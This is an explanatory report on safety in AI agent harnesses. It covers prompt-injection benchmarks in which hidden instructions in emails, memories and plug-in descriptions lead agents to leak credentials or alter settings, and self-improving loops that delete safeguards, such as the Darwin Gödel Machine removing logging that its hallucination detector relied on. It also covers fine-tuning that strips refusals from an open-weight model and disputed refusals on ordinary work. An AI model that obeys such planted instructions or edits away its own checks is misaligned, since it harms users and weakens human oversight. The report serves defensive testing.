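*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) tested 14 pairings of six models and three harnesses. Each of its 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary task, spread over three user messages, and hides a harmful instruction in something the agent will read, such as a setup guide, a plug-in's description, an email or a stored memory. The cases cover six phases of running an agent, from configuring the harness to recovering from an incident. The researchers used simulated services, reset everything before each run, and ran each case three times, for a total of 384 runs per pairing.

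Four of the models ran in all three harnesses, with these attack success rates:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses. The best harness also depended on the model, with MiniMax M3 safest in Hermes and the other three safest in Nanobot. An operator therefore can't choose the top-ranked model and the top-ranked harness separately and expect the safest agent.

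In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away newly replaced credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present a text's source and what the user has authorised, but concede that individual runs can't prove this.

Identifying a risk did not reliably prevent harm, because the model or the harness also has to stop the action. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 54.7%. These percentages add up to 146.9%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the agent both identified a risk and carried out the attack. Still, attacks tended to succeed less often against model-harness pairs that detected more risks.

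Testing only whether the agent finishes its work would miss most of this. In 59% of the OpenClaw runs, the agent completed the user's task and also did something unsafe. Measuring only the attack success rate can miss some harm too. GLM-5.2 had its lowest attack success rate in Nanobot, but in 18.8% of runs there, the harmful instruction left a lasting change that could affect a later session, such as a poisoned memory. In Hermes, this happened in 4.0% of runs.

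Attacks on the harness's configuration succeeded most often in all three harnesses, because they altered security settings during work the user had authorised. This is another reason to keep an agent from writing to its own settings.

Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the runs. Its verdicts on attack success matched fixed checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs. Errors on that scale can't explain GLM-5.2's 42-point gap between harnesses, but they could easily reverse the ranking of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

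### A test procedure

An operator can check an agent's safeguards in four steps:

1. Measure the pair. Run harmful and ordinary tasks on the exact model, harness, settings and tools that the agent will use, and count harm from what changed in files, messages and accounts.
2. Remove one safeguard, repeat the harmful tasks, and put it back. Do this for each safeguard in turn.
3. Swap the model, keep the harness, and repeat the first two steps. Include any cheaper model that the agent falls back on when the main one is unavailable.
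4. Return to the original model, move it to the new harness, and repeat the first two steps there.

These tests should run in a sandbox with simulated accounts, because some of them leave the agent unprotected. An operator changing both the model and the harness should also test the new ones together, since the results of testing each change separately don't predict how the two will interact.

Changing the model and the harness one at a time shows which of them caused a difference. *HarnessSafe* (2026) first compares seven combinations in which both the harness and the model vary, such as Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference between those two could come from either part. Its second experiment keeps Claude Code and changes only the model.

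A harness's average score across models can hide a poor result with one of them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well agents follow rules of conduct for banks. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. But Qwen3.8-flash-next scored 93.6% in a harness with a reviewer and only 82.1% in one where it had to search for the policy. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash showed no significant difference between harnesses.

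A small test can also seem more reassuring than it is. If an agent causes no harm in *n* independent runs, the true rate of harm could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 30 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, so an operator with four safeguards would need 236 runs for the removal tests on one model, 59 for each safeguard. Repeating a few tasks many times isn't enough, because those runs aren't independent.

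A small test can leave it unclear whether a harness makes a model safer. *Enmo Safety* (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a safety harness on 25 items from each of several collections. With the harness, successful prompt injections fell from 8% to zero, but the share of harmful questions the model answered rose from zero to 2.7%. Overall, the harness fixed three items and broke two, which is no evidence of an improvement.

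### How overlapping safeguards hide each other's loss

Removing a safeguard may change nothing in a test because another safeguard blocks the same harm. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, October 2026) calls this effect masking.

So and colleagues measured it with an agent that works in simulated apps and keeps notes of login details. In the harmful tests, the agent's note for the app it needs contains another user's working login, which the task never requires. A fixed check, rather than a model judge, records whether the agent uses that login.

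The harness had four written safeguards. One labelled each note with its owner's name. Another told the agent to use a noted login only if it matched the requester's own record. The third told it to check after logging in that the account was the requester's, and the last was a general rule never to act on anyone else's account. So and colleagues measured the rate of misuse for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. The table shows some of them for the agent's usual model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and for a weaker one, Qwen3-30B:

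| Safeguards in place | Misuse with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13.3% |
| Login match only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| General rule only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

They count a harness as protected if misuse stays at or below 5%, and define its margin as follows:

margin = the fewest further deletions that raise harm above 5%

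With DeepSeek, the full harness has a margin of 2. Deleting any one safeguard leaves it protected, but deleting both the owner label and the login match raises misuse to 5.8%, just over the limit. Part of that misuse arises because the account check requires the agent to look at the account, and the fixed check counts that look as misuse if the account is someone else's. If those looks are not counted, the margin is 3.

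An ordinary before-and-after test is unlikely to reveal a shrinking margin. When So and colleagues deleted a safeguard and the harness stayed protected, new harm appeared in only about 1.6% of harmful tests. Four such tests would have about a 6% chance of detecting it. A set of 200 tests would miss an increase of 0.8 percentage points one time in five.

A more useful test is to remove one safeguard at a time, with the others in place. If harm stays below the limit every time, the margin is at least 2, meaning that at least two safeguards would have to be removed before harm reached the limit. Ten safeguards require ten of these tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

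The loss of a safeguard can also go unnoticed when the model does the same thing by habit. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted a customer-service agent's instruction to ask for confirmation, but the underlying model, DeepSeek, still asked before all 136 changes it made. The instruction seemed useless, but a model without that habit might need it. An operator should therefore repeat the removal tests on any new model before deleting an instruction that appears to do nothing.

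### Agents that edit their own harnesses

Some agents now improve their own harnesses. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a four-stage loop in which software diagnoses failures in past runs, proposes changes to the harness, tests them, and deploys those that pass. The model's weights stay the same. The rule for whether a change passes is called an acceptance gate, and most gates check for better results on a batch of tasks.

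An agent in such a loop can remove a safeguard without anyone intending it. For example, So and colleagues mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent that removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grading software and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. This stops the agent from faking its score, but a change that deletes a safeguard can still pass if it really improves the score.

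So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops to see which safeguard deletions different gates would accept. In most of them, the researchers set up their software to propose deleting one safeguard each round, so the results don't show how often this happens in real products.

One gate tested each change on 40 tasks, about four of them harmful, and rejected the change if any new harm appeared. In one loop, it accepted three safeguard deletions in a row, then rejected five attempts to delete the last safeguard, the login match. The resulting harness misused credentials in 1 of 40 runs (2.5%) with DeepSeek and 23 of 40 (57.5%) with Qwen3-30B.

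In the table of combinations, the login match was enough to protect DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials as often with it as with no safeguards. Qwen's protection came mainly from the owner labels, which the loop had deleted because DeepSeek didn't need them. Keeping all four safeguards in the harness would have protected both models.

This warning applies mainly to moving to a weaker model, because two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs with the same stripped harness. Qwen3-30B also solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few operators would choose it for this job. All four safeguards were text that the model had to follow or interpret. A coded check that blocked other users' logins would not depend on the model in this way.

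### Why a larger test batch can remove more safeguards

A stricter gate accepts a change only if the improvement is statistically significant. This prevents deletions that pass by luck, but some safeguards make the agent worse at its job, and deleting one of those is a real improvement. Whether the gate accepts the deletion depends on this quantity:

standardised gain = average gain per task × √(number of tasks) ÷ standard deviation of the per-task gain

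The gate accepts a change when the standardised gain exceeds about 1.64. Running four times as many tasks doubles the standardised gain for the same average improvement, so with a larger batch the gate can accept smaller improvements. It can therefore accept the deletion of a safeguard that lowers performance by a smaller amount.

So and colleagues tested this with an agent that clears out old files in a simulated computer service. Its main safeguard was to ask the owner before deleting anything. They made some owners fail to answer, so that the safeguard cost the agent a known share of its ordinary tasks. The table shows how many of six loops ended with harm above 5%:

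| Ordinary tasks lost to the safeguard | Batches of 20 | Batches of 40 | Batches of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Not tested | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | Not tested | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not tested |

The results for 120 tasks are less certain because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of only 60. If each task had been counted once, the gate would have rejected four of the ten deletions it accepted. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

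Adding more harmful tasks to the batch helps only with deletions that expose harm immediately. In one experiment, harmful tasks made up half of each batch, and the gate still accepted all 17 masked deletions it checked.

### Remedies for masked erosion

So and colleagues compared several gates on the agent that handles logins, with six loops for each. The harness started with a margin of 2:

| What a change must do to pass | Loops ending with harm above 5% | Average margin left | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
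|---|---|---|---|
| Improve results | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Improve results, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Improve results and pass 120 harmful tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Improve results and stay protected after each single removal | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Improve results by a statistically significant amount | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With the 120 harmful tests, the agent stayed safe on its usual model, but five of the six harnesses ended with a margin of only 1. The removal tests left slightly more margin and led to much less misuse after the swap to Qwen.

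The significance rule did best here because these safeguards hindered the agent little, so deleting them rarely produced a statistically significant gain. The rule also blocks useful changes, and would accept a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time. In a version of the file-clearing test that allowed fewer steps, the safeguards hindered the agent much more, and seven of twelve loops under this rule lost their protection.

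In that setting, requiring removal tests kept all six loops protected, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 35 percentage points lower than under the simplest gate. Freezing only the rule about asking the owner also protected all six and lowered the rate by just 5 points. This is a much better tradeoff, but the operator has to know which rule matters, and removal tests can identify it.

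An agent's behaviour can change even when the text of its safety rules stays the same. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, and scored its changes on task success alone. All three final harnesses kept every credential rule word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the template for the agent's notes so that it told the agent to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek followed the safety rules anyway. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. With three harnesses and seven incidents, this is only a case study, but comparing the old and new safety rules would not have revealed the problem.

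So et al. recommend keeping safety-critical behaviour where the improvement software can't edit it, and retesting the harness whenever the model changes. Environment limits and coded checks in a read-only location meet the first recommendation.

### Harnesses designed for one model and one kind of work

Operators could also build a separate harness for each model. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this by searching for a combination of written policy and code to suit one model in one domain, such as finance. A coding model proposes a harness, a separate reviewer looks for rules that would be easy to evade, and the software uses both attacks and ordinary tasks to test the harnesses that pass review. The ordinary tasks are needed because a harness that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the attacks alone.

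They built 15 harnesses, for five models in three domains, and tested them on tasks that the search hadn't used:

| Measure, averaged over the 15 pairs | No defence | Tailored harness |
|---|---|---|
| Success of harmful requests from the user | 50.9% | 12.6% |
| Success of hidden instructions | 40.4% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 83.1% | 79.8% |

Harnesses for the same domain protected largely the same things, but used different methods for different models. For work with files, the harness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a reminder not to trust tool output and used a second copy of Sonnet to judge doubtful actions. GLM-5 followed hidden instructions more often, so its harness had coded filters for dangerous commands, hidden folders and secret files.

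Reusing a harness like Sonnet's with a weaker model could be risky. If the weaker model replaced Sonnet as both agent and judge, the agent would resist attacks less well and the judge would miss more of them. The coded filters in GLM-5's harness would still block the same commands after a model change, although they might needlessly restrict a more careful model.

An existing defence applied unchanged to different models can also protect some better than others. Li and colleagues tested a defence called DRIFT on file tasks. It cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 51.4% to 20.0% with Kimi-K2.5, but only from 62.9% to 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each figure comes from 35 attacks, and Li and colleagues adapted DRIFT to the test themselves.

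*SafeHarness* (2026) reports steadier results for a multi-layer defence, which lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour by 19–24 percentage points across three harness designs and two models. But both models came from DeepSeek, so the results provide little evidence about switching to another developer's model. When Li and colleagues tested SafeHarness on models from three developers, it reduced attacks but lowered the completion of legitimate tasks under attack by an average of 16.8 points.

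The tailored harnesses transferred well to new tools and tasks. Li and colleagues built them on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, and ran them unchanged on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. No attack succeeded on either test, and the agents completed 75.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, slightly more than the 73.3% they completed without a defence. With CaMeL, a strict defence that also stopped every attack, they completed none. The test changed the tools and tasks but not the model, so it doesn't support moving a tailored harness to a different model without retesting it.

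The reviewer seems to be an important reason the tailored harnesses work on unfamiliar tasks. When Li and colleagues left it out, the harnesses did as well or better on the tasks used in the search, but their scores on new tasks (completion minus attack success) fell by an average of 19.5 points. One harness built without the reviewer protected personal data only when the agent called tools named "query_customer" or "query_account". If a new harness gave the same tool another name, the rule would stop applying without an error message. After changing a harness, an operator should therefore trigger each rule on purpose, then rename the files and tools in the test and trigger it again.

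## Delivering an agent when one laboratory supplies both model and harness

Most harness makers have to fit their software to a finished model. A laboratory that supplies both can also train the model to suit the harness, run some of the harness's checks on its own servers, and update the two together. These measures make some safeguards harder for operators to remove, but the laboratory can remove nearly all of them.

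### Training a model inside its own harness

OpenAI trains its Codex models "in the presence of the harness", according to Gabriel Chua of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026). During training, the models learn to use the harness's tools, follow its loop and check their own work, so the harness needs fewer instructions for these tasks. SpaceX did something similar with Cursor, a coding tool it bought in 2026. The company said its AI unit had spent months training a model jointly with Cursor (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

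A model that has learned one set of tools can do worse with another. Cursor's engineers Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit a file by writing a patch that lists the changes, while Anthropic trains its models to supply the old text and its replacement. Either model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and causes more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it learned in training. It also writes separate instructions for different versions of a model, and spends weeks on these adjustments when a laboratory gives it early access to a model.

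*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, made a tool-calling error that older Claude models didn't. The harness Pi has an editing tool that accepts several changes at once, each with a field for the old text and a field for the new. The newer models sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique", and Pi rejected the calls. When Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 made the error about 20% of the time, although the edits themselves were correct in the calls he inspected. A setting that restricts the model to permitted fields eliminated the error.

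Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code silently discards unexpected fields and accepts several names for the same field, so a model trained there could make these mistakes and still complete its task. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation. The Codex models he tried didn't get worse in the same way, though he had no access to GPT-5.6.

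Such errors could weaken a safeguard because coded checks read the same fields. Suppose a tool accepts a file's location under either of two names, but the check that protects secret files reads only one of them. A model that used the other name would accidentally bypass the check. Harness makers can prevent this by rejecting calls with unexpected fields, or by running the check after the harness converts each call to a standard form.

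A model's trained habits can also conflict with an approval step. OpenAI advises other harness makers using GPT-5.3-Codex to start from its own prompt and editing tool. It also advises them not to ask the model for a plan or progress updates, because this can make the model stop before it finishes the work. An operator who wants a person to approve the plan first should therefore test whether the model still completes its tasks.

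The laboratory's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Tunguz, an investor, cites a test by Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 set a record for code security in Cursor, not in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. A laboratory's first harness may also leave much room for improvement. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. A laboratory that tests for dangerous abilities in a poor harness could therefore underestimate them.

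These reports cover errors and performance, not whether a model also becomes less cautious outside the harness it trained in. It plausibly does, since Bai and colleagues found large differences in safety when they moved models between harnesses. But none of the three harnesses they compared came from the models' developers.

### Who can remove what under each form of delivery

A laboratory can run the whole harness on its own servers. For example, Claude.ai runs Claude's code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's infrastructure that keeps files for only one session. The user can't edit the harness or the container's limits. However, the agent can't reach files on the user's computer or keep a lasting workspace. Anthropic says this keeps both the possible damage and the agent's usefulness low.

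A closed client such as Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where it can reach the user's files and programs. Anthropic doesn't publish most of the code, but it has published the source code of the sandbox, so outsiders can inspect that part of the harness. An operator can still alter a copy of the client, as people did after the Claude Code leak. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids companies that build Claude Code into their products from modifying the program or removing any of its ways of signing in. These terms deter changes somewhat, because Anthropic can cut off a company that breaks them, but they don't prevent a company from making the changes.

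With an open client such as Codex, operators are supposed to adapt the harness. Bonamy and Choi explain that another company's application can set where the agent runs, which tools it has and which actions need approval. Codex then enforces those settings. In OpenAI's demonstration, an agent helps manage delayed shipments, and a person must approve each rebooking. A company that copied the design could leave out the approval step, but OpenAI would still control access to the model and its hosted services.

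Other laboratories also publish their harness code. According to the newsletter writer rickhigh, SpaceX's AI unit publishes the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, and DeepSeek publishes a harness in which even the sandbox is a plug-in. An operator could replace that sandbox without changing the rest of the code.

The table names who can remove each safeguard when the agent uses the laboratory's hosted model:

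| Safeguard | Harness on the laboratory's servers | Closed client | Open client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and hosted filters | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Coded checks and approval steps | The laboratory | The laboratory, or an operator who changes the settings or alters the program | The operator, by changing the settings or the source code |
| Limits on files and network | The laboratory | Whoever controls the computer | Whoever controls the computer |
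| Permissions in a connected service, such as a database | The service's owner | The service's owner | The service's owner |

If the main worry is that an operator might edit the harness, the harness is safest on the laboratory's servers. If the worry is that the laboratory might weaken a safeguard, the customer needs limits that the laboratory doesn't control. With Claude.ai, these are mostly the permissions on the services the customer connects.

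### Changing a harness from a distance

The laboratory can also change a client on the user's machine without releasing a new version. In late October 2026, users noticed two new sentences in Claude Code's prompt for Claude Opus 5.5, which tell the model to build original games but not to recreate a specific existing one, even under another name. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* reports that Anthropic delivered the instruction remotely and that users had found no local setting to disable it. Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the change on 30 October and said that using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates the company's policy.

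According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), the instruction seems to apply only to Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so the same model in another harness wouldn't receive it. To stop every customer from copying games with Claude, Anthropic would have to use training or a hosted-service safeguard.

Even in Claude Code, the instruction only makes refusal more likely. One developer, who makes digital versions of board wargames for paying clients, said that Claude kept working on these projects after the instruction appeared, and began refusing when asked whether the new rule applied to them.

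### Limits on other companies' harnesses

In 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions with outside harnesses. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a change on Anthropic's servers early in the year stopped several of these harnesses from working, including OpenClaw and OpenCode. In February, Anthropic revised its terms so that only its own products could use a subscriber's login. In April, it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw.

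Anthropic's stated reason was the load on its computers. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the company had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000–5,000 of computing at Anthropic's usual prices. Even the lower figure is five times the $200 monthly price of one of the larger plans. By one estimate, more than 135,000 such agents were running.

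OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then moving to "lock out open source". He had joined OpenAI in February, so he was criticising a competitor, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in bringing users to its own harness. The Next Web doesn't establish whether cost or that interest mattered more. The restriction is consistent with the cost explanation, because customers could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they paid by usage.

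Anthropic then changed course more than once:

- In May, it said that subscribers could use outside harnesses again, with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes this as an opening for OpenAI to attract heavy users to Codex.
- On 15 June, it paused that plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that outside applications would go on using the subscriber's ordinary limits.
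- In July, the developer Junaid (2026), in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reported that Pi still warned him it would charge by usage. The treatment may have depended on how an outside program connected to Claude.
- By late October, Anthropic's terms still barred outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications, or from sending their users' requests through a subscription. They could use API keys instead.

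None of this directly adds or removes a safeguard, but a higher price can lead a user to switch to another harness or a cheaper model, which changes the safeguards.

OpenAI gave different reasons for ending Cursor's access to its models. On 28 August 2026, it notified SpaceX that access would end on 12 November and that it would provide no future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It mentions that Twitter broke a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI added that it normally uses custom contracts with large partners to provide for "safety at scale", and that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its upcoming model, GPT-6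 Astra.

OpenAI didn't claim in its notice that Cursor's harness was unsafe. Ending the contract also wouldn't have kept OpenAI's models out of Cursor, because developers could still connect supported models with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). IDC's analysts saw the decision as OpenAI using access to its models to compete, because it weakened a rival to Codex.

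OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December. Under a new agreement, Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and also gets Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that OpenAI has improved its own safeguards. But Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies haven't described the protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they address OpenAI's earlier concern. Clubic repeats commercial explanations from TechCrunch, such as OpenAI's wish to raise its revenue before going public, but nobody has confirmed them.

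### Access tiers

A provider that controls the model can give different customers different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's fuller cyber functions to a limited group. A customer who wants weaker safeguards needs the provider's permission but doesn't have to do any technical work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security specialists this kind of permission.

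A delayed release differs from a tier because it limits who has the model at all. OpenAI launched Astra for selected organisations first and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers in the following days. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defenders strengthen important systems and safeguards improve.

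Tiers let a provider help a legitimate security team without loosening the filters for everyone. Their safety depends on how well the provider knows who is using the account. If an approved company resells its access or lends out its login, people the provider would have refused also get the weaker safeguards.

The Russian article *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) describes tighter Anthropic rules, in force from 12 November, that ban reselling subscriptions through outside proxies and giving false information about a product or its end users. They apply to customers who reach Claude through the API or a cloud service as well as to users of Anthropic's own products. Anthropic can respond to violations with a warning, slower access, suspension or a permanent ban. Companies that offer Claude Code inside their own products must also have each user sign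 in with their own account or key. The rules protect Anthropic's revenue, but they also make it easier to trace misuse to a person.

The provider must still detect false information to enforce a ban on it. A criminal who passes the provider's checks, or steals an approved account, can do whatever the account's tier allows until somebody notices. The provider should therefore monitor the accounts with the weakest safeguards most closely.

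### When the laboratory switches off the safeguards

Laboratories also remove safeguards, often to test a model. If a hosted filter blocks a dangerous request, testers can't see what the model would have done without it. They need to know because the filter can fail and some customers may get a service tier without it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests with classifiers switched off.

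Such tests rely more on the environment to stop harmful actions. If a model's training misses 5% of harmful actions, a hosted filter 10% and a network rule 1%, and the three fail independently, then 0.005% of harmful actions get through. Switching off the filter raises this to 0.05%. If the network rule is also missing, it rises to 5%, a thousand times the original rate. Anthropic's tests with Irregular, in which Claude attacked real systems, lacked both the filter and the network rule. Before turning off a filter, testers should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that they can't.

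When one laboratory supplies both the model and the harness, only that laboratory can remove both the trained refusals and the hosted filters, and it can also change the harness. Customers may not hear about these changes. Their best check is to repeat a fixed set of safety tests on a schedule and after each announced update. The test accounts should have the same access tier as the staff's accounts, because results may differ between tiers.

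### Arguments over concentrated control

One argument for joint supply is accountability. If one company supplies the model and another the harness, each can blame the other's component when the agent causes harm. With a single supplier, the customer knows whom to ask for a repair, and the supplier can match events in the harness to activity on its servers. OpenAI used a version of this argument when it cited its responsibility for Astra.

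Speed is another advantage. Anthropic could change Claude Code's instructions on games without waiting for anyone to install an update, and it can correct the wording just as quickly. But a laboratory can also loosen a rule for everyone the same way. Anthropic warns customers that a remote tool can change after they approve it, whereas they can read a local tool's code and keep using the same version. The warning is about tools from outside suppliers, but it applies equally to a harness that takes instructions from its maker's servers.

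Such changes also make refusals harder to explain. When Claude refuses because of the game instruction, the user gets an ordinary message with no label to distinguish it from a refusal that comes from training. Around the same time, a former Tom's Hardware writer found that Opus 5.5 in Claude Code would no longer check software he was developing, although Opus 4.8 still would. He guessed that Anthropic had added another hidden rule. According to IBTimes UK, some complaints from this period concerned separate cybersecurity safeguards. Ronacher left Fable out of his tests because he couldn't rule out that Anthropic's classifiers would silently give him a different model.

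Anthropic hasn't published criteria for telling a new game in an old genre from a copy, or figures on how often the instruction causes refusals. The wargame developer appealed but later acknowledged that the publishers hadn't authorised the projects, so the refusals may have been correct under Anthropic's policy. A published rule would have let the developer check whether the projects were allowed before taking them on. It would also help people evade the rule, but that matters much less for a rule about games than for a safeguard against weapons.

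Lock-in makes all of these problems worse, because a customer who dislikes a safeguard can't easily leave. Junaid complains that a Claude subscription works only with Anthropic's servers and that access through the big cloud companies costs more, so subscribers stop work when Anthropic's servers fail. This is one customer's complaint, but the dependence is real. Training the model and harness together may increase it if models get worse at using other companies' tools. Cursor's experience suggests that a skilled harness maker can recover much of the lost performance, at least when the laboratory cooperates.

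Relying on a single supplier can also make several safeguards fail together. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, one Claude model judges another's commands, and the two may share weaknesses. A filter from another developer might have different weaknesses, but it could be worse at judging commands, so an operator should compare the two filters before switching.

One laboratory's control over both model and harness is easiest to defend when it prevents severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and harder to defend when it enforces disputed rules about ordinary work. A company that buys such an agent can let the laboratory control refusals and still set its own database permissions and network rules and store its own logs. It can also keep a second model and harness tested and ready, so that an outage, a new refusal or a cancelled contract doesn't force it to switch to an untested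 agent.

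## Releasing or deploying agents built on open-weight models

A company that runs an agent on an open-weight model doesn't depend on the model developer's servers, prices or terms. It also lacks the developer's hosted filters, monitoring and account checks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its safeguards still work. The developer has to consider this before publishing the weights, because it can't take them back.

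### How capable and common open-weight agents are

The best open-weight models are roughly four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates from September: about four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and 4.4 months on the length of task a model can complete. Mozilla based the 4.4 months on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months therefore gives closed models this advantage in task length:

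2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best open model can handle a seven-hour task, the best closed model can handle one of about twelve hours. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but small changes in either trend would shift that date considerably.

Other estimates are similar. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which in July put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. *Open source*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, gives a figure of two to five months from Hugging Face's autumn report. In 2024, Epoch AI put the lag at 5–22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). These estimates don't all measure the same thing, but the gap seems to have shrunk.

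Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In November, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The Russian article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 lost only to Claude Opus 5.5 in blind coding tests. These models can run in open harnesses such as OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, and Codex can also send its requests to another company's model.

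Lower prices are a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

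### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Attackers can modify an open-weight model after its release, so a developer that measures only how often the model refuses harmful requests won't learn how dangerous a modified version could be. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the most dangerous version of it that they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

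They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, harmful training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. To simulate that attacker, they used OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for better attempts.

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none. Its score on a general science test stayed about the same. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory procedures to which another model had added mistakes. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 practice challenges, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

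Wallace and colleagues then compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with the leading open-weight models of the time:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, but often by little |
| Outside biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |
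| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks to break into | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

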